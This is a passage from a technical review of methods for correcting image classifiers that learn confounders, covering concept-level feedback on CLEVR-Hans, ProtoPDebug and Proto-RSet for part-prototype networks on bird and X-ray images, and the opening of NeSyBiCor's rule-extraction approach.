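In the main experiment, the simulated user gave the complete and correct definition of each class. For comparison, Stammer and colleagues trained an ordinary image network, a shortened ResNet34, and corrected its Grad-CAM heat maps with exact outlines of the objects that mattered. Both corrections used the squared-error loss. The table gives balanced accuracy on the clean test pictures, averaged over five training runs:

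| Model | Hans3, before | Hans3, after | Hans7, before | Hans7, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, corrected through heat maps | 70.34% | 70.77% | 84.50% | 89.26% |
| Concept model, corrected through its table | 81.71% | 91.31% | 90.97% | 94.96% |

All of these models scored at least 96% on the validation pictures, which still contained the confounders. On Hans3, the uncorrected concept model scored 98.55% on these pictures, almost 17 points higher than on the clean test, so readable concepts alone did not protect it from the confounders.

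On Hans3, correcting the heat maps barely helped, although the corrected maps clearly picked out the right objects. In the appendix's results by class, the ordinary network recognised only 12% of the first class both before and after correction, and assigned most of the rest to the second class. It got at least 97% of the other two classes right. Nearly all its errors therefore came from the grey cube, and an outline of the cube cannot exclude its colour.

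The concept model gained almost 10 points from correction on Hans3, but it was already 11 points ahead of the ordinary network before correction. Stammer and colleagues suggest that attributes such as material were more evident in the concept model's table than they were to the ordinary network. The concept model's detector had also learned from attribute labels that the ordinary network never received. The gap between the two corrected models, 91.31% against 70.77%, therefore reflects both the feedback and those labels.

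On Hans7, pixel-level feedback raised accuracy by 4.8 points, slightly more than the concept model's gain of 4.0, although the concept model had fewer errors left to correct. The paper's heading "Visual XIL fails on CLEVR-Hans" is therefore accurate only for Hans3, the smaller dataset. The ordinary network's accuracy on the first class of Hans7 rose from 43% to 73%, even though that class's confounder was the same grey cube that pixel-level feedback could not correct for on Hans3.

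Stammer and colleagues say Hans7 is easier to begin with because it has more classes. More of its training pictures therefore contain a large grey cube without belonging to the first class, which makes grey less reliable evidence for that class. This may also explain why outlines helped, although the experiments do not test it. If a grey cube alone does not identify the class, a network benefits from checking for the cylinder too, and the outlines direct it to both objects.

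The corrected concept model's remaining errors on Hans3 seem to come largely from its detector. When the researchers gave the Set Transformer the true attributes instead of Slot Attention's predictions, correction brought test accuracy close to 100%. Yet the corrected model had scored 100% on the validation pictures with the same detector. Perhaps the confounders still helped it on those pictures when the detector made mistakes, or perhaps the detector made more mistakes on the new combinations of attributes in the test.

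The researchers also measured how far the explanations differed from the true definitions on the test pictures. Correction reduced this error by 73% on Hans3 and by 54% on Hans7. A reduction was expected because training directly targeted this measure. However, the error fell by only 29% for the class with two red objects and for the class with three spheres. Both classes require counting, and Stammer and colleagues suspect that the Set Transformer counts poorly.

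### Correction with a single rule

A person with the full definitions hardly needs a trained classifier to tell her what belongs to each class. The more realistic test gave the concept model only one instruction, that grey should never count for any class, and used Ross and colleagues' penalty. Stammer and colleagues ran it on Hans3, where no definition mentions grey:

| Clean test pictures | Before | With the rule against grey |
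|---|---|---|
| First class | 52.98% (± 9.60) | 83.50% (± 8.44) |
| All three classes | 81.71% (± 3.09) | 83.26% (± 6.46) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations over the training runs. The first class improved by about 30 points, far more than the standard deviations. One sentence from a user largely corrected the errors on the class with the grey cube. In the ordinary network, the outlines had not improved this class at all.

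Accuracy over all classes rose by only 1.6 points, well within the spread. The classes are equally large, so overall accuracy is the average of the three class accuracies. The second and third classes must have averaged about 96% before correction for overall accuracy to reach 81.71%, but they averaged only about 83% with the rule. The rule thus made the model worse on the two classes that had nothing to do with the grey cube, and these losses cancelled most of the gain on the first class.

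The paper describes the overall effect as a minor advantage and does not explain the losses. The penalty may have been too strong. The researchers multiplied it by 20 in this experiment, whereas in the main experiment they weighted the squared error by 1,000 on Hans3 and by 10 on Hans7. The appropriate strength can therefore vary a lot even between similar datasets. Alternatively, the corrected network may have assigned too many pictures to the first class once a cube of any colour could belong there. The rule also did not address the metal sphere, so the second class kept its own confounder.

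A prohibition can be true for the whole collection and still disturb classes that did not need it, so every class needs checking after a correction. The model reached 91.31% with the full definitions, 8 points more than with the single rule, but those definitions also contain much more information.

### How much the user and the detector had to know

Even in the test with a single rule, the simulated user knew in advance that grey was the problem. A real person would have to notice that "grey" recurs in the cell scores of a few pictures, and tell it apart from colours that are part of a class's definition.

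If the full class definitions are available, one can also apply them directly. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) combines an object detector with class rules written as logic programs, and reports more than 98% accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 and more than 92% on CLEVR-Hans7. This is clearly better than correcting a trained network with the same knowledge on CLEVR-Hans3, but the corrected network's 94.96% on CLEVR-Hans7 is at least comparable. Correction is most useful when a person could not write down the whole definition.

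The detector also needed a great deal of knowledge. CLEVR supplies the shape, size, colour and material of every object because a computer drew the scenes from this information. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) indicates how much the amount of labelled data matters. Its system uses BLIP, a pretrained model that handles images and text, to describe the objects in words. A symbolic learner then searches for class rules that fit the descriptions.

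When the researchers fine-tuned BLIP on the 9,000 training pictures of CLEVR-Hans3, it described every object correctly in only 41% of the test pictures. With 70,000 pictures from CLEVR, it did so in 93%. Rules learned from 250 examples of the classes were 83% accurate with the weaker BLIP model and 100% accurate with the better one. Doubling the class examples to 500 improved the weaker system by only 0.2 points, so more examples did not make up for its poor concept detection.

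*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that models for CLEVR-Hans typically learn from complete concept labels, so it is hard to tell whether they would learn the right concepts without them.

The scenes are also favourable, because the solids stand in front of a plain background and a short list of attributes describes them completely. Stammer and colleagues expected good results on real photographs, because other concept-based models had matched ordinary networks there, but those studies had not tried to correct the models.

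Some later work has tried to make the reasoning part resist confounders without rules from a person. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) combines Slot Attention with a method that compares a new picture with stored cases and resolves conflicts between them through formal argumentation. It reports 75.13% accuracy on the clean test of CLEVR-Hans3 and 62.87% on a modified CLEVR-Hans7. Another argumentation method in the same comparison reached 66.87% on Hans3 but only 15.57% on the modified Hans7. The case-based method lost only a little accuracy between the confounded validation pictures and the clean test of Hans3, but this is of limited use when accuracy is modest on both. Even the uncorrected concept model of Stammer and colleagues was more accurate on the clean test, although the models' different detectors may account for part of the difference.

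### Concepts that nobody listed

A person can forbid grey in this system only because the table has a column for it. If the confounder were a scratch or a pattern of dots that CLEVR's labels don't cover, the person would have no column to mark. *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) addressed this limit with interactive Concept Swapping Networks, which learn unnamed concepts and let a person revise them or add new ones.

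The network compresses a picture and extracts a separate vector $\phi$ for each category, such as colour or shape. Each category has its own list of prototype vectors $p^1, \dots, p^K$, which start out random and without meaning. The network compares $\phi$ with each prototype and then sharpens the resulting similarities $s^k$:

$$s^k = \frac{\exp(\phi\cdot p^k/\sqrt{Q})}{\sum_{l}\exp(\phi\cdot p^l/\sqrt{Q})}, \qquad \Pi^k = \frac{\exp(s^k/\tau)}{\sum_{l}\exp(s^l/\tau)}$$

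$Q$ is the length of the vectors, and $\tau$ is a setting that the researchers lower in steps during training. With two prototypes and similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, the split is 55% to 45% at $\tau = 1$, but 98% to 2% at $\tau = 0.05$. By the end of training, each picture has close to a single choice per category, such as "colour 3, shape 1, size 2". A decoder has to redraw the picture from these choices alone.

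The network learns what the prototypes represent by training on pairs of pictures. Each pair is labelled with an attribute that the objects share, such as colour, but not with the specific colour. The network swaps the two colour codes and must still reconstruct both pictures. This works only if the code contains what the two colours have in common and nothing about shape or size. Two shades of blue therefore end up with the same prototype.

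The researchers tested this on small pictures, each showing one flat shape in one of four forms, four colours and two sizes, using 5,000 training pairs. A simple classifier recovered the true attributes from the network's codes with 99.9% accuracy. With codes from a more conventional network given the same pair information, accuracy was 97 to 98%, depending on the type of classifier.

A person can inspect a prototype by looking at pictures that share it or at the decoder's drawing of it. In two training runs, for example, the network had assigned circles and pentagons to the same prototype. Simulated feedback moved all pentagons to an unused prototype. It also forbade prototypes that the network rarely used for a concept, with a rule of the form "never detect the concept of this prototype". Accuracy, which was already high, rose to 100%.

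To add a half-circle, the simulated user assigned the new shape to an unused prototype, while an additional loss kept the network from changing its codes for the old shapes. Adding a whole category, white spots on the objects, required new pairs of pictures and a new list of prototypes. To allow for new categories, the researchers had included an unstructured part in the network that could store whatever the named categories left out.

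These experiments expanded the vocabulary but did not correct a classifier that relied on a confounder. Stammer, Memmel and colleagues also note that reconstructing an image may not be enough to learn fine distinctions, and that scenes with several objects would need an extra step to separate the objects.

The same group later applied a new system, *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), to CLEVR-Hans. It learns concepts from pictures without labels or pairs. It assigns each object to a slot, divides the slot into blocks that tend to represent different properties, and groups similar block values into clusters. Each cluster becomes a concept with an arbitrary code such as "C4", and a person finds out what it means by looking at examples.

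The researchers tested the system on a simplified CLEVR-Hans3 in which a single object defines each class. The large cube was again grey in training but had arbitrary colours in the test. The classifier scored 99.22% on confounded validation images and 79.29% on clean test images. Its explanation for the first class included "large" but also four separate concepts for grey, one of which also covered red. Forbidding only one of these four would have left the others in place, a problem that CLEVR's labelled columns had avoided.

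Two alternative methods then used simulated feedback to correct the classifier. The first used a loss on explanations, which substantially reduced the effect of the confounder. The second set every concept for grey to zero and retrained the classifier. It worked even better and avoided having to balance the explanation loss against cross-entropy. The classifier could still have identified grey objects by their lack of any colour concept, but the improvement suggests that it relied little on this. The comparison used only one trained model, so it does not show how reliably the second method outperforms the first.

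Deleting a concept is simple when it is irrelevant to every class, as grey is here. If grey were part of the definition of one class and a confounder for another, deleting it would remove information needed to recognize the first class. In that case, a loss can penalize the use of grey only on pictures of the second class.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) uses the Binder's concepts, with one network selecting concepts as evidence and another classifying from the selection. It corrects the classifier differently, by including some pictures without the confounder in the training set. The paper reports that this made the classifier more robust on both CLEVR-Hans datasets, even with few such pictures. Somebody still has to know what the confounder is to collect them, but doesn't have to find its codes among the learned concepts.

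## Rejecting learned image parts: ProtoPDebug on birds and chest X-rays

The CLEVR-Hans model could follow a rule about an attribute only if its table had a column for that attribute. A part-prototype network doesn't need such a table, because it learns its own concepts as small pieces of training images. A person can reject one of these pieces on sight, even without a word for it.

### Classifying by comparison with stored parts

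Chen and colleagues introduced the part-prototype network, or ProtoPNet, in 2019. A part-prototype is a stored piece of a training image, such as the head of one albatross. The network classifies a new image by how closely the image's patches resemble the stored parts.

An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of vectors, each describing one patch. In the experiments on birds and X-rays described here, the grid has 7 × 7 positions and each vector has 128 numbers. A part-prototype $p$ is a vector of the same length, and its similarity to a patch vector $q$ is

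$$\text{act}(p,q) = \log\left(\|p-q\|^2+1\right) - \log\left(\|p-q\|^2+\epsilon\right)$$

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite for an exact match. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, an exact match scores 18.4, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. For each part, the network keeps only the highest score among the 49 patches, so a beak counts wherever it appears.

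Every part belongs to one class. The score of class $y$ is a weighted sum over all the parts, $\sum_j w_j^y a_j(x)$, where $a_j(x)$ is the highest similarity between part $j$ and any place in picture $x$. During most of training, a part has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others. If the two albatross parts have similarities of 4 and 2 and the only other part has a similarity of 3, the albatross class gets a score of 4 + 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. A softmax converts the class scores into probabilities.

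Training adds two terms to cross-entropy, one that pulls a class's parts towards patches in that class's pictures and one that pushes them away from patches in other classes' pictures. From time to time, it also replaces each part with the nearest real patch from its class, so that a person can look at it. A separate step afterwards fits the weights.

For any prediction, the network can show each part's source image, a heat map of where the part matched, and the part's contribution $w_j a_j(x)$ to the class score. The class score is the sum of these contributions, so they are exact, whereas methods such as LIME estimate contributions from a model's inputs and outputs.

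### Why deleting a bad part is not enough

In a ProtoPNet, a confounder can influence a prediction only if some part responds to it. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues used this fact to build a correction method, ProtoPDebug, in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022). If every training picture of the Crested Auklet, a seabird, contains a blue square, one of the parts learned for that class will probably show the square, and a person looking through the parts can pick it out.

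She could delete the part and retrain the others, but one of them could then learn the same square. She could also freeze the remaining parts and refit only their weights. This works badly when the confounder is strong, because training did little to make the other parts useful while the square was enough to identify the class.

Bontempelli and colleagues observed both problems in pictures with planted squares. In one class, both parts had learned the square, so deleting them would have left nothing to classify with. When they added a loss term that kept the parts of a class different, one part learned the square and the other responded to something irrelevant.

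### The forbidden set

ProtoPDebug therefore keeps a record of what a person has rejected and uses it in all later training. In each round, the program goes through the parts one by one and shows the training images that best match each part, with a heat map on each image. It shows five images per part in the bird experiments and ten in the X-ray experiment.

If the person clicks on a match to mark it as a confounder, the program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the part's response. It converts the cut-out into a vector with the same image network and adds it to a forbidden set. She can forbid it for one class or for all classes. For example, snow may be good evidence for the class "winter" but a confounder for "wolf", while a scanning artefact is irrelevant to every class. She can also mark good matches, whose cut-outs go into a second set of parts worth keeping.

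Once she has seen all the parts, the program fine-tunes the network with two additional losses. The forgetting loss is

$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}^y,\; f\in\mathcal{F}_y}\text{act}(p,f)$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal{P}^y$ contains the parts of class $y$, and $\mathcal{F}_y$ contains the cut-outs forbidden for that class. The maximum selects the highest similarity between any part of a class and any of its forbidden cut-outs. Suppose a class has two parts and a forbidden cut-out of sky, and the parts' similarities to the sky are 4.6 and 0.7. Only the 4.6 counts, so training moves that part away from the sky. If the other part's similarity becomes the larger of the two, training moves that part away instead. Deleting a part does not stop the remaining parts from becoming similar to the sky.

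The remembering loss works in the opposite direction, with the set $\mathcal{V}_y$ of cut-outs worth keeping:

$$\ell_{\text{rem}} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}^y,\; u\in\mathcal{V}_y}\text{act}(p,u)$$

Because of the minus sign, training lowers this loss by raising the weakest similarity between any part of the class and any good cut-out. Taken literally, the formula rewards making every part resemble every good cut-out. If the person approved a beak and a wing, training would pull the beak part and the wing part towards both cut-outs, which could make the parts more alike than she intended.

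The complete loss is $\ell + \lambda_f\ell_{\text{for}} + \lambda_r\ell_{\text{rem}}$, where $\ell$ is the ordinary ProtoPNet loss. The rounds continue until the person finds no more confounders.

Bontempelli and colleagues made one change to the standard ProtoPNet, switching off the step that replaces each part with a real image patch. On confounded data, this step drew the parts closer to the confounders and would have made the uncorrected network look worse. In their experiments, each part is therefore a learned vector that a person judges by its best matches.

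### Three cut-outs against a mask on every picture

Pixel-level feedback also works on ProtoPNets. Barnett and colleagues developed a method called IAIA-BL for a network that classifies masses in mammograms. A person supplies a mask $m$ for a picture, with 1 on relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and training adds

$$\ell_{\text{iaia}} = \frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{(x,m,y)\in D}\left(\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}^y}\|(1-m)\odot \text{attr}(p,x)\| + \sum_{p\notin\mathcal{P}^y}\|\text{attr}(p,x)\|\right)$$

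where $\text{attr}(p,x)$ is the heat map of part $p$ on picture $x$ and $\odot$ multiplies two maps pixel by pixel. The first inner sum penalises the parts of the correct class for responding outside the relevant region. It resembles the penalty of Ross and colleagues, with the response of a part in place of a gradient. The second penalises parts of other classes for responding anywhere in the picture.

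To compare the two kinds of feedback, Bontempelli and colleagues took the first five species from CUB200, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. For three of them, the Black-footed Albatross, the Laysan Albatross and the Crested Auklet, they placed a coloured square at a random position in every training picture, using a different colour for each species. The test pictures had no squares. The researchers expanded the five species' 150 original training pictures to 4,500 by rotating and distorting them.

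ProtoPDebug received one forbidden cut-out for each colour, three in total. IAIA-BL received masks for three pictures, or for 5%, 20% or 100% of the training set. All the networks classified the training pictures almost perfectly, but they differed on the clean test:

- With three masks, IAIA-BL did no better than an uncorrected network.
- More masks helped, but even with a mask on every training picture IAIA-BL did not match a network trained without squares.
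- With three cut-outs, ProtoPDebug did match it.

The feedback was simulated and came at the start of training, so this comparison does not test whether a person would have found the squares. The researchers tried four widely spaced strengths for the IAIA-BL penalty and chose the one that scored best on the test set. Using the test set favoured IAIA-BL, although a finer search might have found a better setting.

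The comparison was fair to masks, because a square occupies its own region of the picture. ProtoPDebug has the advantage because one cut-out of a blue square applies to every picture in which a part might respond to one, while a mask applies only to the picture it was drawn for.

A cut-out of the grey cube, however, would contain its shape as well as its colour. The person sees a patch, but the network compares 128 numbers, and she cannot tell which of them represent colour. All the confounders that Bontempelli and colleagues tested lay outside the evidence the network should have used. Their results therefore show that concept-level feedback can take less effort than masks, but not that it can separate two properties of the same object, as the rules on CLEVR-Hans did.

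### Backgrounds that nobody planted

A second experiment used the birds' real surroundings as confounders. The researchers made a difficult test set by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto the backgrounds of other species. They then trained one network on complete photographs and another on birds without backgrounds. They chose the 20 species where the two networks differed most for training, then selected five of these to receive feedback.

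The published version of the paper used real people for this feedback. In each round, a new group of ten laypeople from the recruitment platform Prolific looked at highlighted patches and said whether each showed some part of the bird or only background. A patch counted as a confounder if at least 80% of the group said it showed only background. People took six seconds per image on average and agreed 96% of the time.

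Agreement may have been a little higher than in ordinary use, since the participants could earn a bonus for agreeing with one another. The question was also easy, because people can tell a bird from a branch without the training needed to tell a relevant bone spur from an irrelevant one.

Correcting one confounder sometimes led the network to rely on another. Before correction, the network had learned to use branches to recognize two of the five species and sky to recognize a third. After the first correction it mostly avoided these, but it now used the sea, which nobody had yet forbidden, to recognize the albatross. In an earlier run, described in the first version of Bontempelli and colleagues' paper, forbidding tree branches for one species led the network to use a chain in the background. Even in the experiment with planted squares, ProtoPDebug sometimes relied on the water.

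Forbidding one background doesn't stop the network from relying on another background instead of plumage. A person who inspected the network only once would miss the sea, because no learned part showed it at the time. The forbidden set therefore has to grow over several rounds and keep its earlier entries.

The number of background patches fell from 19 of 97 in the first round to 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third. The procedure then stopped, because the program accepts a part once its best match is free of confounders, and the three remaining background patches were weaker matches.

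The table gives F1 for each of the five species. The uncorrected figures are the same in both versions of the paper, but the corrected ones are not:

| Species | Uncorrected | Corrected, first version | Corrected, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed Albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied Flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Green Violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Seaside Sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
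| Cliff Swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The first version reported a mean gain of 0.08, but the gain calculated from its figures is 0.06. In the published version the mean gain is 0.13, and about four-fifths of it comes from the flycatcher and the violetear. Between versions, the sparrow's gain fell from 0.09 to 0.01 and the flycatcher's rose from 0.02 to 0.26. Neither version reports the spread over repeated runs for this experiment, so the improvement for any one species is very uncertain.

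The five species were the worst affected by their backgrounds out of 200, so an average species would have less to gain from correction. The researchers chose them partly to show how much correction could achieve. The paper doesn't report how the correction affected the other 15 species in the network. This matters because a correction can harm classes it was not meant for, as the rule against grey did on CLEVR-Hans.

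Bontempelli and colleagues also measured how much of each part's strongest response fell on the bird. After correction, the average was 90%. They report 68% for the uncorrected network, but the ten values in their table average 72%, so the gain was about 18 points. In four of the five species, the two corrected parts have the same value to two decimals. Both parts may match the same piece of the bird, since the network had no loss term to keep them different.

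### What the clicks cost

Bontempelli and colleagues say their method needs a fraction of the annotation that masks require. In the experiment with squares, it needed three cut-outs, compared with masks for all 150 original pictures. That comparison counts only the corrections. To find the three squares, a person would also have had to look at the good parts. With two parts for each of five species and five images for each part, one round means inspecting 50 heat maps.

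At six seconds each, that takes five minutes. The Prolific groups needed 9 to 15 minutes per round, because many heat maps had more than one patch to judge. Nobody timed mask drawing in the same study, but outlining 150 birds by hand would surely take longer.

However, inspection takes longer as the number of parts grows. A ProtoPNet for all 200 species with ten parts per species has 2,000 parts. Showing five images for each part would mean 10,000 heat maps, which would take almost 17 hours to view at six seconds each, and a new round would begin after every correction. A person would have to inspect only the classes she already suspected.

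### Chest X-rays

The medical test used chest X-rays of people with COVID-19 and people without lung disease. DeGrave and colleagues had already shown that classifiers trained on these images rely heavily on confounders from the way hospitals took or annotated them. The training set had 7,390 negative images but only 250 positive ones. It combined two collections, one from 2017, before COVID-19 existed. All the positive images therefore came from the other collection, and any peculiarity of that collection would help predict the disease.

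The test set came from two further collections, with 1,147 negative and 597 positive images. Members of the laboratory gave the feedback themselves, reasoning that people had agreed so well about the bird images. They rejected only obvious errors, such as parts that responded to arms, elbows or areas outside the body. They left it to a medical expert to decide which areas of the lungs should count.

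After several rounds, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The researchers call this a substantial improvement, and the relative gain is large, but the starting point was extremely low. If the figure is F1 averaged over the two classes, as in the experiment with coloured squares, a program that labelled every test image positive would also score 0.26, and one that labelled every image negative would score 0.40. The match at 0.26 fits the paper's description of the uncorrected network, which predicted COVID-19 far too often. The corrected network was clearly better than either program, but its score is still far too low for a doctor to use it.

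The remembering loss helped a lot here, though the bird experiments had not needed it. The researchers used it only late in the process, when they also weakened the ordinary clustering and separation terms. Without it, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 in the third round and 0.40 instead of 0.54 in the fourth. When confounders are everywhere in the images, a person apparently also has to point out some good evidence.

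### Choosing among models that are already good

ProtoPDebug must retrain the network after each round, and its losses only penalize the forbidden parts, so a part can survive if it lowers the other losses enough to offset the penalty. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid both problems by calculating a large set of good models in advance. When a person rejects a part, their program, Proto-RSet, picks a model from the set that doesn't use it.

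The name comes from the Rashomon effect, the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Finding all good ProtoPNets would be intractable, so Donnelly and colleagues keep the image network and parts of one trained model fixed and vary only the weights $w$ in the final sum. They also let each part count only towards its own class. For a model with 2,000 parts and 200 classes, this reduces the largest stored matrix from about 640 gigabytes to 16 megabytes. The paper's figures are eight times higher, apparently because bits were counted as bytes.

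With everything else fixed, the loss has a single lowest point $w^*$, and near that point it is approximately a bowl. The good models are those whose loss does not exceed a limit $\theta$:

$$\ell(w^*) + \frac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^T H (w-w^*) \le \theta$$

The matrix $H$ describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around $w^*$. In most experiments, the limit was 10% above the lowest loss.

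Rejecting part $j$ means requiring $w_j = 0$. The models in the ellipsoid that meet this requirement form a flat slice, which is a smaller ellipsoid, so the person can reject another part in the same way. If no model in the ellipsoid has $w_j = 0$, the program reports to her that every model in the set uses the part.

An invented example with two parts shows why this differs from deletion. Suppose the best weights are 3 and 1, the lowest loss is 0.50 and the limit is 0.55. Let $H$ have 0.02 on its diagonal and 0.015 elsewhere, so the two parts often respond to the same pictures and can partly replace each other. Setting the first weight to 0 and leaving the second at 1 raises the loss by ½ × 0.02 × 3² = 0.09, to 0.59, which is above the limit. If the second weight rises to 3.25, the loss is only about 0.54 and the model is still in the set. In a real case from the paper, removing one part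 of the Least Auklet raised the weight of another from 5.0 to 9.0.

A person can also require a part to have a minimum weight. If no model in the set meets her requirements, the program can add random patches from the training images as new parts and calculate a new set.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method with six networks on images of birds, cars and dogs, removing up to 100 random parts from each model. Test accuracy stayed about the same, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Deleting the parts outright and refitting the other weights also preserved accuracy but was much slower.

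That last result seems to contradict the warning by Bontempelli and colleagues about deletion. The number of parts probably explains the difference. Their networks had two per class, so a confounder could easily take over both, while the models in this test had at least eight per class before training. Random parts are also less likely to be the ones a class depends on.

### What 31 users removed

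For their user study, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 of the 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species. The resulting model had 1,509 parts, and the researchers identified 27 that clearly responded to squares. They asked people on Prolific to find and remove such parts. Fifty-one people finished, but the researchers rejected 20 of them for either finding two or fewer of the 27 parts or removing more than two parts from pictures without a square.

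The remaining 31 users removed 81 parts on average, three times the number the researchers considered clearly confounded. They needed 33.6 minutes, of which Proto-RSet's calculations took 2.1. The researchers then applied the same removals with other methods:

| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 min | −0.5 points (± 0.7) |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 min | +0.8 points (± 10.4) |
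| Set the weights to zero | none | −6.4 points (± 2.9) |
| Retrain the weights with a penalty on removed parts | 8.4 min | −0.6 points (± 0.6) |

ProtoPDebug needed about 45 times as much computing time. The difference in total time is smaller if a person also spends half an hour looking at parts, roughly two hours against half an hour. But with ProtoPDebug she would wait an hour and a half to see the result of her corrections, which makes several rounds impractical on a model of this size.

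The validation pictures had no squares, so a successful correction should have improved accuracy on them, but with Proto-RSet it fell slightly. A part that detects an orange square contributes little to a picture without one, so removing it changes little. Proto-RSet also cannot improve the remaining parts, because it changes only the weights. ProtoPDebug can change the parts themselves, and the large spread in its results means that it sometimes improved the model a great deal and sometimes damaged it.

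Donnelly and colleagues also checked how well each method had carried out the feedback of one randomly chosen user who had found all 27 parts. After ProtoPDebug, 6.3% of the model's parts (21) still lay mainly on a coloured square, compared with 0.5% (7) after Proto-RSet. The counts are closer than the percentages because the ProtoPDebug model used far fewer parts overall. The user had not rejected the seven parts left after Proto-RSet, and the method would have removed them if she had. ProtoPDebug does not guarantee that rejected parts will disappear, but it had only one round of feedback here, and its designers intended the user to look again and reject what was left.

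### When the program refuses

Proto-RSet lets a part be removed only if the loss on the training pictures stays within a set limit, and those pictures contain the confounder. The more useful a confounder is in training, the more its removal raises this loss, so Proto-RSet is more likely to block it. Donnelly and colleagues accounted for this in the user study by raising the limit from 10% to 20% above the lowest loss. They could do so because they had planted the squares themselves, but someone correcting a real model would not know how far to raise the limit.

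The researchers encountered this problem when they applied Proto-RSet to a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types. They judged that ten of the model's 21 parts either missed the lesion or duplicated another part. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet did not let them remove the tenth. When they deleted it anyway, along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

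The researchers present the refusal as protection against an unreasonable request. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a part that responds to areas outside the lesion and adds 12 points of accuracy could well be a confounder that works in both sets. The researchers were not dermatologists and could not determine which explanation was right.

A further experiment suggests that the model did not need the part, and that removing it had failed only because none of the other existing parts could replace it. The researchers added 25 random patches as new parts, nine of which showed mainly background. After they removed those nine and all ten of the original targets, the remaining 27 parts gave the same accuracy as the original model.

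*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* applied another part-prototype network to skin cancer and bone fractures. The network's learned parts made unwanted text in an X-ray easy to notice, and people corrected the network by directly switching off undesired parts.

If a part responds to a wing in some pictures and to a branch in others, switching it off loses the wing as well as the branch. ProtoPDebug can partly avoid this, because a person judges each match separately and can forbid the branch while approving the wing. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) instead splits the part in two. In its user study, people decided whether a part was inconsistent, then sorted its patches into two concepts. After the program made a part for each concept, they judged whether each new part was more consistent than the old one.

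## Reading rules out of a trained network and retraining it: NeSyBiCor

A person can correct part-prototype networks and the concept model that Stammer and colleagues built on a fixed table of attributes because their designers gave them concepts. Most image classifiers have no built-in concepts. Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary trained network. Their method, NeSyBiCor (Neuro-Symbolic Bias Correction), extracts rules from the network, lets a person list the concepts those rules should and should not use, and retrains the network to match that list.

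The extraction step is NeSyFOLD, an earlier system by the same group (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024).

### Filters as true or false statements

NeSyFOLD works on convolutional networks. Their layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image or the output of the layer below. Each filter produces a map with one number per position, and the number is high where the filter's pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer, filters tend to respond to objects, such as beds, or parts of objects. Further layers normally turn these maps into class probabilities, but NeSyFOLD replaces those layers with rules.

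Rules need statements that are either true or false, so the program reduces each map to a single yes or no. It squares all the numbers in the map that filter $k$ produces for image $i$, adds them up and takes the square root. If the result $a_{i,k}$ exceeds a threshold, the filter counts as active:

$$\theta_k = \alpha\,\bar a_k + \gamma\,\sigma_k$$

Here $\bar a_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of filter $k$'s values over the training images, and the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.6 and $\gamma$ to 0.7. A filter with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 has a threshold of 9.5, so it is active for an image with a value of 12 and inactive for one with a value of 8. This gives a table of zeros and ones with a row for each training image and a column for each filter. The table doesn't show where a filter responded or how strongly.

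### Default rules with exceptions

FOLD-SE-M, a program by Wang and Gupta, uses this table to learn default rules, which normally hold but allow exceptions. The textbook example is that something flies if it is a bird and not a penguin. A rule for images might be that a picture shows a bathroom if the bathtub filter is active, the bed filter is inactive and an exception, defined by a separate rule, does not apply.

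FOLD-SE-M builds a rule for a class by adding conditions that cover many pictures of the class and few others. If the rule still covers some pictures of other classes, the program swaps the roles of the two groups and learns a description of the unwanted pictures, which becomes an exception to the rule. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. One setting limits the ratio of unwanted to correct pictures that the main part of a rule may cover, and another sets the minimum number of pictures a rule must cover.

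The rules are written in answer set programming, a logic language in which a statement counts as false unless there is evidence for it (Rader and Russo, 2025, *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*). "Not bed" in a rule therefore means that the bed filter stayed below its threshold, and the picture may still contain a bed that the filter missed.

The finished rules form an ordered list, and the first rule that applies to a picture determines its class. A rule far down the list can look odd in isolation because it is only tried on pictures that matched none of the earlier rules.

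### Naming the filters

At this point the rules contain only filter numbers. To replace these with words, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images that activate a filter most and compares the filter's maps with segmentation masks from ADE20k, a dataset of many everyday scenes in which people have labelled every pixel with the object it belongs to.

For each concept $c$, the program calculates a score from the region $R$ where the filter responds:

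$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\text{pixels of } c \text{ inside } R}{\text{pixels in } R}$$

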